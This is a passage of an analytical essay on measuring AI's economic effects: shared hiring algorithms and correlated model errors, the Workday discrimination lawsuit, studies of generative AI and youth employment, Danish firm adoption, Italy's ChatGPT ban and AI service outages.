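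The plan for dividing the money does use estimates of harm. IBTimes UK reports that each tenant's share will depend on the rent they paid and on an estimated overcharge for their local market, between 2% and 13%. These estimates are higher than the 1.4% that Calder-Wang and Kim's paper implies, but because the fund is fixed, only the ratios between markets matter. If two tenants paid the same rent in markets with estimated overcharges of 4% and 8%, the second gets twice as much. If the true overcharge in every market were a quarter of the estimate, using the true figures instead would give both tenants the same amounts as before, apart from the effect of a $10 minimum initial payment. In a trial of the remaining claims, however, tenants seeking damages would have to show that they overpaid and by how much.

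RealPage's settlement with the Department of Justice may eventually provide new evidence, because RealPage will stop using recent data from competitors. If that data helped keep rents high, users' rents should then fall. Doane and colleagues expect rents to rise instead, because they think such data makes landlords compete harder. Comparing users with non-users would help test these predictions but would probably understate the change, since non-users adjust their rents to their competitors'. Many users may also have changed how they set rents after the first lawsuits in 2022, so there may be no clean "before" period.

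## Hiring screens built on the same model

Ten employers each receive applications from the same 10,000 people and use software to reject half of them. If the ten screens work independently, an applicant's chance of failing all of them is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so about 10 people get no interviews. If all ten employers use the same screen with the same settings, 5,000 people get none.

| How the employers screen | Applicants each employer rejects | Applicants all ten reject |
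|---|---|---|
| Ten independent screens | 50% | 0.1% |
| Two independent screens, with five employers each | 50% | 25% |
| One shared screen | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checks the employers one at a time finds a 50% rejection rate in every row. Applicants also average five interviews in every row, but when the employers share one screen, half the applicants get ten interviews and the other half get none. To detect this, the auditor would have to follow individual applicants across employers.

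An employer can't detect how a shared screen affects the number of applicants rejected everywhere by experimenting only with its own screen. If one of ten employers replaces the shared screen with an independent one, its own rejection rate stays at 50%, but the share of applicants rejected by all ten falls from 50% to 25%.

### Monoculture and outcome homogenisation

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) compares shared algorithms to a crop monoculture, in which one disease can destroy a whole field of similar plants. The paper also shows that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of hiring without any such shock, even if it judges candidates more accurately than the recruiters it replaces.

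Suppose two firms want to hire the best candidate in a large pool. A recruiter recognises her 50% of the time, and an algorithm does so 70% of the time. Recruiters at different firms make independent mistakes, but if both firms use the algorithm, they either both recognise her or both miss her. If both recognise her, she picks one at random.

| | Firm 1 hires her | Firm 2 hires her | Either firm hires her |
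|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm uses. But once both use it, each is less likely to hire her than when both relied on recruiters. The direct effect is positive but the total effect is negative, as with the freelancers' writing assistant. Kleinberg and Raghavan find that this can happen in a wide range of standard models, though it doesn't always.

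Later theoretical work suggests that the loss is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared system can be as accurate as many separate ones if it combines several independent algorithms. In its simulations, a combined system performed best, separate algorithms came a close second, and a single shared algorithm was somewhat further behind.

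These results concern the quality of the people firms hire. A combined system still gives every employer the same ranking, so in the ten-employer example it would leave 5,000 people without an interview no matter how accurate it was.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use the term "outcome homogenisation" for the same people getting the same result from every decision-maker. They propose that it increases when systems share components, such as training data or a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that companies adapt to particular tasks). They also note that it can occur without any shared algorithm, which makes its cause hard to establish.

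### Correlated errors in language models

Employers that buy different language models may not get independent judgements, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of over 350 models, mostly using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong answers, so random errors would match a third of the time. On the other, with 349 models, errors matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

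Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for company and architecture, so buying from different companies may provide less variety as models improve. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the shared errors may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer.

They also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and compared the results with human ratings for a quarter of the pairs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. This may overstate how similar the models are, because the same human rating serves as the correct answer for all of them. If that rating is two points too low, it adds two points to every model's measured error. If the human ratings were as error-prone as the models',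 two models with independent errors would still show a correlation of 0.5.

Kim and colleagues then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a varied mix of models, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates, so that figure doesn't measure unfair rejections.

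In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) examined which part of a model's training makes its decisions resemble other models'. For ten open models from ten companies, they compared the base version, trained to predict text, with the post-trained version, trained further to make it more useful. Each model repeatedly chose which of two invented applicants to call back for a job. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age.

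An applicant counts as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If a coin toss decided which applicant each model favored, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The base models excluded 5.6% and the post-trained models 17.3%.

Most of this increase comes from agreement about things other than race, sex and age. Post-trained models based their choices more on how well an applicant's skills, degree and past job titles matched the vacancy. A set of models that chose at random would exclude hardly anyone, but employers would have no reason to use them. A higher exclusion rate can therefore be a side effect of assessing applicants better.

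Differences between demographic groups are harder to defend. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of applicants over 40 and 14.5% of younger ones, although the two groups of invented applicants were otherwise equivalent on average. In eight of the ten models, post-training shifted choices against older applicants. An audit of one model could reveal its bias but could not show that most of its competitors share it.

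An applicant who gets no interviews in such a simulation could still find a job, because a firm whose first choice goes elsewhere can make another offer. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because several firms wanted them and they could choose. But sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant only about twice as likely to get a job, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose independently at random.

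### Four million applications through one vendor

The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of applicants for a position.

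Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If rejections had been independent across positions, each with a rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% received none, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation. Bommasani and colleagues' baseline, which allows for differences between positions, also gives rates well below those observed.

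This excess isn't necessarily an effect of sharing a vendor. Compare two invented markets in which ten employers each reject half of all applicants:

1. Half the applicants are strong and half are weak. The employers use separate screens, and each screen independently makes the wrong decision 20% of the time.
2. All the applicants are equally good. The employers share one screen, which arbitrarily rejects half of them, but recruiters at each employer independently overrule it 20% of the time.

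In both markets, 5.4% of applicants fail everywhere, and the records of who failed where would look the same. But only the second market has a shared screen, and replacing it with independent ones would reduce that figure to 0.1%. By Basse and Bojinov's test, such records alone don't identify the effect of sharing a screen. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so their data can't show which market pymetrics more closely resembles.

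In a study by Patrick Kline and colleagues, 108 large US companies received about 83,000 fictional applications, and the rate at which applicants failed at every company they applied to was close to what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues had designed the applicants to be equally appealing, so even employers who agree completely about merit could appear to decide independently. Bommasani and colleagues also had to treat similar résumés as one person's, because the same résumé rarely went to several companies.

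The pymetrics system does make shared errors likely in one respect, because it stores a person's game results and reuses them for any application in the next 330 days. Someone who plays badly because of a headache is judged on that result by every pymetrics client they apply to in that period, whereas separate vendors would probably test them again.

The same records show how averages across a vendor's clients can hide discrimination. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines call for scrutiny when the ratio is below 0.8. But Bommasani and colleagues found that 10.6% of positions, when checked separately, had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. An auditor therefore needs figures for each position to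 find discrimination, and records that link each person's applications to find people who fail every screen they face.

### The statistical cost of a shared model

Data from a thousand firms can contain surprisingly little information if their errors are correlated. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

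Here n is the number of firms and r is the correlation between their errors. With 1,000 firms and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000/500.5, or about two. Adding more firms hardly increases it, because it cannot exceed 1/r, which is two in this case.

Suppose each firm's rating of an applicant typically misses her true ability by 10 points. If the firms' errors are independent, the average of 1,000 ratings would typically miss it by about 0.3 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average would typically miss by about 7 points, because half of the variance in the errors is shared by all the firms and doesn't average out.

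The formula applies to a simple average when all the firms' errors have the same variance. If errors are more correlated between some pairs of firms than others, r is the average correlation over all pairs. For example, if ten vendors with independent errors each supply 100 firms, and each vendor's clients make identical errors, the average correlation is about 0.1 and the effective sample size is 10. The formula doesn't give the share of applicants who fail every firm's screen, which also depends on the firms' thresholds and on how their errors coincide among the lowest-rated people.

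How much information is lost also depends on the question. A researcher might ask whether firms that add a second interviewer hire better people. If all the firms use the same screen, its errors affect firms with and without a second interviewer equally and largely cancel, so data from a thousand firms can give a precise answer. But because the errors cancel, the comparison can't reveal the harm they cause.

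Comparing different vendors has the same weakness if they build on the same base model. Suppose that model deducts 10 points from anyone with a career gap, and vendor A's additional training deducts another 2 while vendor B's deducts none. The comparison would show a 2-point difference whether or not the base model had a penalty, so it can't identify the 10-point penalty. Vendors that use different base models provide a better comparison, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that those models will share some errors too.

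A researcher can avoid this problem by changing the application instead of the vendor. If two versions of a résumé differ only in the career gap, the difference in their scores is the full penalty, which is 12 points for vendor A and 10 for vendor B. Bone and colleagues used this approach to measure age bias. The approach identifies how a detail affects a screen's decision, but not whom employers would have hired without the screen.

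### How employers can restore variation

Employers rarely use a shared model in exactly the same way. They can write different instructions for it, set different thresholds or let recruiters overrule it. Bone and colleagues acknowledge that their ten models all followed the same procedure, which may not represent how employers use them.

Different thresholds help only partly. Suppose ten employers use the same scores but reject different shares of applicants, from 30% to 70%. The bottom 30% still fail everywhere, because even the most lenient employer rejects them. Different criteria help more, because they can change how applicants rank.

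Pymetrics customises its models by training each one on a client's own employees. Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, including those for jobs they had never applied for. Every applicant passed at least 52 models. When the simulation covered only jobs sought by people with overlapping applications, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce their risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Customisation therefore restored much, but not all, of the variation. Some employers did not customise their models, and the researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company.

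Human review can restore more. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which recruiters with fewer applications to read shortlisted people from the bottom half of an algorithm's ranking 18% to 31% of the time. In the second invented market, recruiters overruling the screen 20% of the time reduced the share of people who failed everywhere from 50% to 5.4%. This works only if recruiters read the rejected applications and judge them independently. The average pymetrics position attracted about 2,400 applicants, too many for anyone to read.

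### Mobley v. Workday

How much employers vary is also a central question in a US lawsuit against Workday. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's human resources and finance software. Derek Mobley, who sued in 2023, says companies using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours (Infobae, *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA*, 2026). Workday denies the claims and says its tools consider only qualifications.

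Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, as The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group disproportionately, even if nobody intended it. To win as a group, the applicants essentially have to establish four things:

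- Workday acted as the employers' agent, a theory the court allowed to proceed in July 2024, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).
- Workday's AI tools scored, sorted, ranked or screened the applicants in question.
- The tools, and not just the employers' own choices, put a protected group at a significant disadvantage.
- The same evidence can answer these questions for everyone in the group.

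Measuring a hiring tool's disparate impact does not require an estimate of its total effect, which is how outcomes differ from what they would be if no employer used it. Suppose every employer uses a tool that passes 50% of men and 35% of women, a ratio of 0.7. Without it, recruiters would have passed 50% of men and 30% of women. The tool has a disparate impact, yet more women pass than would without it. If every employer instead used a screen that rejected the same half of men and the same half of women, the screen would have no disparate impact by sex, but half of all applicants would get no interviews.

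In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people over 40 to join an age discrimination claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. Lin wrote that whether the system has a disparate impact on people over 40 "is susceptible to common proof", regardless of how much weight particular employers give it (MLex's *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status* (2025)). The standard at that stage is low, and courts look more closely once the parties have gathered evidence, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights.

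In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring wider claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination as a class action (Hoff (2026), in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, the plaintiffs' expert analyses found disparities of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. These figures make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they don't measure the size of the disparities. With a million applicants in each group, pass rates of 50% and 49% would differ by about 14 standard deviations. If the analyses treated repeated applications by the same person as independent, the figures would also overstate the strength of the evidence.

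On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the class action and asked the court to break up the age group. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises both filings. Workday says the lawsuit concerns three features that two companies built with different training data and that each customer configures for itself. It also says that the data contain no ages, that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, and that there is no evidence the tools scored most of the 15,000. The court has not ruled on these arguments, and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

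Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence that the tools make no difference. People joined the lawsuit because employers had turned them down, so their accounts would consist mostly of rejections from both groups even if the tools had rejected many people who would otherwise have got interviews.

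A better comparison would use the records of all applicants, including successful ones, before and after each employer turned a feature on. It could help show whether the tools changed whom those employers rejected. It would still not measure the total effect, because people who fail the screens at the 112 employers may apply to the other 500 and compete with applicants there.

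## Generative AI and employment, with no unexposed economy to compare

ChatGPT became available in most of the world soon after its release in November 2022, so economists have no untouched economy to compare with the rest. Most studies of generative AI and jobs instead compare occupations, firms or industries that are more exposed to it with ones that are less exposed. In its simplest form, such a study fits a straight line:

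employment growth = c + s × exposure

The slope, s, shows how much faster or slower employment grew where exposure was higher. The intercept, c, is employment growth in an occupation with no exposure. It includes both the growth that would have happened without AI and any effect AI had equally on all occupations. If AI reduced growth by 2 percentage points in every occupation, c would be 2 points lower and s would be the same. Nobody could detect this loss from the line, because nobody knows what c would have been without AI.

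*The Missing Intercept* (Wolf, 2021) is named for the same problem in research on how changes in spending affect the whole economy. *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (Truth on the Market, 2025) explains that the effect on the treated group equals the gap between the groups plus the treatment's effect on the comparison group. In the freelancer example, the gap (the slope) corresponds to b, and the effect on the comparison group (the missing intercept) corresponds to g.

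Macroeconomists can sometimes recover the common effect that comparisons between more and less exposed groups miss. Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025) estimate common and relative effects together in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, and apply their method to government spending and stock returns. These rise and fall repeatedly, which gives researchers many episodes to study, whereas generative AI has arrived only once and its use has mostly grown since.

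Another option is to build a structural model, as Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) do in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*. Their model separates AI's direct replacement of labour from the indirect effects of workers and demand moving elsewhere. In any such model, the indirect part depends on assumptions about, for example, how easily people change occupations and how much more customers buy when prices fall.

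### How AI reaches less exposed workers

Suppose law firms start using AI to draft contracts and hire fewer paralegals. This can affect care workers, café staff and builders, whose own work AI has barely changed:

- Some would-be paralegals become care workers. Employment in care rises, so the employment gap between the two occupations is larger than the loss of paralegal jobs. But the extra applicants may also hold down care workers' pay, and then the pay gap understates how much paralegals have lost.
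- Cafés near the law firms lose lunch customers and hire fewer staff. A comparison between paralegals and café staff then understates the loss of paralegal jobs.
- Contracts get cheaper, and clients spend the savings on renovating their offices. Builders hire more people, so comparing paralegals with builders overstates the loss.

All three can happen at once, so even the direction of the error is uncertain. Koca makes a similar point about exposure scores, which leave out the competition that less exposed workers face when others move into their occupations.

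The same problem makes some apparently reassuring figures hard to interpret. EIG (2025), a US think tank, found that unemployment was rising among the most exposed workers but rising even faster among the least exposed. AI may have had little to do with either increase, or people who would once have taken office jobs may have been competing for other jobs. The figures also depend on how researchers classify people without jobs. They usually use a person's last occupation, so a graduate who has never had a programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

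### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. The paper uses records from ADP, a US payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

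Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by about 19% relative to the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Base pay hardly changed.

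The paper describes the 19% as the shortfall from where employment would be if it had "kept pace" with less exposed jobs. That is not the same as where it would be without AI. Even if the two kinds of occupation would have grown equally without AI, the common rate of growth is unknown. The exposed occupations held about 57% of the young workers' jobs at the start, so total employment in this age group ended at about 98. Three possible worlds would produce these figures:

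| Both groups without AI | Effect on exposed jobs | Effect on other jobs | Effect on all young workers' jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | −9 | +12 | 0 |
| 110 | −21 | 0 | −12 |
| 115 | −26 | −5 | −17 |

In the first world, AI moves young people from one kind of job to another without reducing their total employment. In the second, the less exposed group is a valid control because AI doesn't affect its employment, which isn't true in the other two. In the third, the less exposed occupations lose jobs too, perhaps because their customers have less to spend. ADP's records would be the same in all three, so by Basse and Bojinov's test they don't identify AI's total effect on young people's employment.

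Workers may also have moved to employers outside the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms. The American Community Survey, a government survey, covers all kinds of employer. In that survey, young workers' employment growth between 2022 and 2024 differed by about 2 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, a gap that was not statistically significant. The gap in the ADP data was 13 points. Within professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree (21 and 23 points). The disagreement comes mostly from education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of it, since the unweighted gap is about 5 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying the size of the ADP gap to the whole economy, and say their results are descriptive, not causal estimates.

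### Disputes over exposure

The paper measures exposure mainly with ratings by GPT-4, a language model, of how well language models could help with each task. The ratings describe what AI could do, which may differ from what employers use it for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also use the Anthropic Economic Index, which records how often people use Anthropic's model Claude for each occupation's tasks, and whether Claude does the task for them or helps them do it.

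Usage data have a different weakness, which is that they cover one company's customers and hiring can affect usage as well as the reverse. If a firm stops recruiting junior programmers, the senior ones may give Claude the work that juniors used to do. Programming then looks more exposed because hiring fell. The researchers base their main results on the March 2025 release, which came more than two years into the period they are trying to explain.

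They reply that the pattern doesn't depend on one measure. With five alternative measures, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds falls by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grows in the least exposed. Later releases of the Anthropic index also show declines where people use Claude to automate tasks, though the results for uses that assist workers are mixed. This is a good answer to the worry that one set of ratings is unusual. But if the same kinds of office job score high on every measure, the measures share any confounding that comes with those jobs.

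Education is the most serious example. In no occupation in the least exposed fifth do more than 35% of workers have a college degree, so there are few similar occupations to compare. Here are the estimates for 22- to 25-year-olds in the researchers' primary sample for these tests, which follows firms from 2018:

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap between the most and least exposed fifths |
|---|---|
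| Nothing | −18 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9 points (significant only at the 10% level) |
| All three | −8 points (not significant) |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect, because language models are best at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach. They treat 18 and 9 points as the ends of a range. Their separate analysis of occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees is a better reply. Among these occupations, employment also fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, which a shock to graduates alone wouldn't explain.

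Timing is another problem, because research by Morgan Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic boom, and that the gap was back to its old level by November 2022. The fall then continued for more than three years, which is persuasive evidence that the end of the boom was not the whole cause, but does less to rule out other lasting changes, such as the effects of school closures on people who are now 22.

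Critics have also blamed the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Adjusting for rates makes almost no difference, and the gap kept widening after they peaked. However, the researchers measured sensitivity to interest rates using earlier shocks that mainly affected goods-producing industries, so the measure may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler dispute the result for remote work. In their data from online professional profiles and job adverts, accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between exposure and hiring.

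Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider the pattern by age their most direct evidence about the mechanism. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10% lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on the automation measure, and this difference shrinks steadily with age. Higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. A general hiring freeze might, because people without a job depend on hiring more than people who have one. As evidence against that explanation, the researchers find a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, where entry ages differ less between exposed and unexposed work.

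### Danish firms that adopted early

A study of firms can replace exposure ratings with records of who uses AI. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a September working paper from Denmark's central bank, combine an official survey of firms' technology with a register of every wage payment in the country. The European Union's statistics office dropped its AI questions in 2022, but Denmark kept asking them. The researchers can therefore identify firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and follow them month by month:

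1. They fit a trend to each firm's employment in 2021 and 2022.
2. They measure how far its later employment departs from that trend.
3. They compare these departures between the adopters and firms in the same industry that report no AI use.

By late 2025, employment relative to trend was about 11% lower at adopters than at non-adopters. For example, if trends implied 100 workers at both an adopter and a non-adopter, the adopter might have 80 and the non-adopter 90. The calculation doesn't count the 10 workers missing from the non-adopter, but AI could be one reason they are missing, perhaps because the firm's customers now use a chatbot instead of buying its services.

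The whole gap comes from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent workers, which were about 15% below trend. Larger adopters stayed on their trends. As in the American data, firms mainly hired less, and wages didn't respond. At adopting firms, employment was about 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations, compared with 7% in other occupations.

Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm's strategy may determine both whether it uses AI and how many people it hires. The method also depends heavily on the trends, which come from two unusual years. If many adopters had grown quickly after the pandemic and would have slowed down anyway, extending that growth to 2025 would create a steadily widening shortfall much like the one in the data. Adopters and non-adopters followed their trends almost identically before 2023, but this is weak reassurance because the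 researchers fitted the trends to those same years.

Researchers will not be able to run this comparison on firms that adopted AI recently. The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, and Bonin and colleagues write that the remaining non-users are "no longer a credible comparison group". The firms that still don't use AI increasingly have little use for it or have other problems.

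The paper also estimates how much adopters contributed to employment changes across whole industries. Industries more exposed to AI lost employment relative to others, but only about a quarter of that difference came from adopters shrinking more than their peers. The rest arose because exposed industries contained more shrinking firms, whether or not those firms had adopted AI. The quarter can't be read as AI's share of the decline, because it may include the effects of adopters' wider strategies, and the rest may include job losses at non-adopters that lost business because of AI.

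*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), another study of Denmark, reaches a different result. It links surveys on chatbot adoption to official records and finds precisely estimated null effects on earnings and hours, for both workers and workplaces. The results may differ partly because people who already have jobs can keep their hours and pay while firms recruit fewer newcomers. That wouldn't explain the result for workplaces, where less hiring should eventually reduce total hours. Different definitions of adoption might explain it, as might the large adopters that Bonin and colleagues find unaffected.

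### How losses and gains can coexist

According to *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis compared combinations of state and industry in the United States, such as finance in Ohio, that were more and less exposed to language models. They found that employment and wages grew faster in the more exposed ones, particularly for younger and more educated workers. ProMarket reports that production also rose, but that most of the extra revenue went to profits.

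This need not contradict the payroll evidence on young workers, because an industry employs people in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Suppose an economy has 400 young workers, half in software and half in construction. Programmers in software and clerks in construction are exposed to AI, while sales and installation staff in software and builders in construction are not. Half the software companies adopt AI. AI makes software cheaper, so software companies sell more. They cut their programmers from 100 to 90 and expand their sales and installation staff from 100 to 130. Construction companies cut their clerks from 20 to 16 and expand their builders from 180 to 192.

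| Young workers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 120 | 106 | −12% |
| Other occupations | 280 | 322 | +15% |
| Software industry | 200 | 220 | +10% |
| Construction industry | 200 | 208 | +4% |
| Software companies that adopt AI | 100 | 105 | +5% |
| Software companies that don't | 100 | 115 | +15% |
| Everyone | 400 | 428 | +7% |

Exposed occupations grow more slowly than others, the exposed industry grows faster than others, and firms that adopt AI grow more slowly than their competitors. These comparisons are all correct, but none shows whether the economy would have had 400 or 450 young workers without AI.

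The example shows that the results can be compatible, but it does not show that each study has separated AI from other causes. It also does not explain why exposed industries gained employment in Johnston and Makridis's study but lost it in Denmark. Demand may have grown more in the United States, for example, or something other than AI may have driven one of the results.

National figures still show no clear effect of AI on employment. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) says that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, reported on 14 October 2026 that it had found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. The lab also found no clear sign that shifts in the mix of occupations had followed AI's arrival. Its *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) had reached similar conclusions a year earlier.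 That report found the mix changing somewhat faster than in the past, but the change had begun before AI was widely used at work.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* looks at the mix of occupations because, if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. A stable mix is good evidence against sudden mass replacement in particular occupations, but the mix would also stay the same if AI reduced employment by 5% in every occupation.

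The mix can also hide a loss concentrated among newcomers. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations. An 11% fall in employment among these exposed young workers is at most about 0.6% of all jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

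Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, find signs of such a change in US data on people moving between jobs. Since language models arrived, the rates of finding and switching jobs have fallen more for workers with high exposure and adoption than for other workers. If firms hire fewer people and fewer people leave, employment can stay level even as getting hired becomes much harder.

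### Italy without ChatGPT

Researchers with no unexposed economy to study might learn something from one that suddenly loses access to AI. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned late that month. Because the ban covered the whole country, its effects in principle include those that Italian workers have on one another, which a trial on individuals would miss.

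The first results came from Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), who studied over 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They estimated that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this result in a later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compares over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it. They record whether each user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, which happened on about 23% of days. The ban's estimated effect on this share was +0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.9 to +2.1, so the average effect was far from a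 halving.

Less experienced users (those who opened their accounts since 2017) became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days. Project owners also accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced users produced about as much as before but seemed to resolve fewer reported problems. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers to programming questions and that beginners had trouble spotting them. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

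The ban removed only one product, and only for people who obeyed it. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, still worked, as did the chatbots Claude and Bard. Italians' searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, jumped within days. Many Italian programmers may therefore have kept using AI. One of the study's checks also compares Italians and foreigners who work on the same projects. If a French programmer takes over a task that an Italian colleague can't finish, the comparison counts it twice, once as lost Italian output and once as added foreign output, as when a booking moves between listings in a price test.

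Investors reacted more strongly than programmers did. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian companies with more exposure to the technology underperformed those with less by around 9% during the ban. Because both groups were Italian, the comparison cancels out any fall in the whole market, so the intercept is missing again. The 9% is also too large to be the value of a month's work with ChatGPT. A company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose less than 1% of its value if it lost a whole month's profit. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter regulation.

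### Service outages

Outages avoid some of these problems because they usually come without warning and affect a service's users in many places at once. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes research by Cheng Qiang, Lin Pengkai and Zhao Yue on eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted about two hours on average, and trading volume fell roughly 10% from its usual level. The drop became clear only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret information rather than to place trades. The drop was larger for companies with news that day.

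*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found smaller declines among individual investors, whose trading volume fell by 5.6% and number of trades by 6.3%. Cheng and co-authors likewise found larger declines among professional investors.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, uses outages to separate writing software from running it. Ethereum, a public blockchain, records both new trading programs and the trades they make. Wu matched these records with a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers:

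| | Compared with normal |
|---|---|
| Traders releasing a new program, day of an eight-hour outage | 67% |
| Traders releasing a new program, two days later | 66% |
| Arbitrage trades by programs already running | no clear change |

Releases rebounded on the third day. Programs unrelated to trading showed no similar fall, which makes a coincidence less likely, but the blockchain doesn't record who was using AI.

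These results are good evidence that people relied on AI at the time of the outage, but they depend on what one measures. Someone who looked only at trades would conclude that AI hardly mattered to this market, although it may have helped write the programs that made them. The number of addresses active in arbitrage quadrupled between late 2024 and late 2026. AI may have contributed to that growth, which an eight-hour outage doesn't undo.

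### Why an outage doesn't bring back the old economy

Suppose a translation agency adopts AI, gradually reduces its staff from ten to four, and sells more translations at lower prices. Its system then fails for a day:

| | Translators | Pages a day |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI having arrived | 10 | 100 |
| With AI | 4 | 120 |
| During the outage | 4 | 40 |

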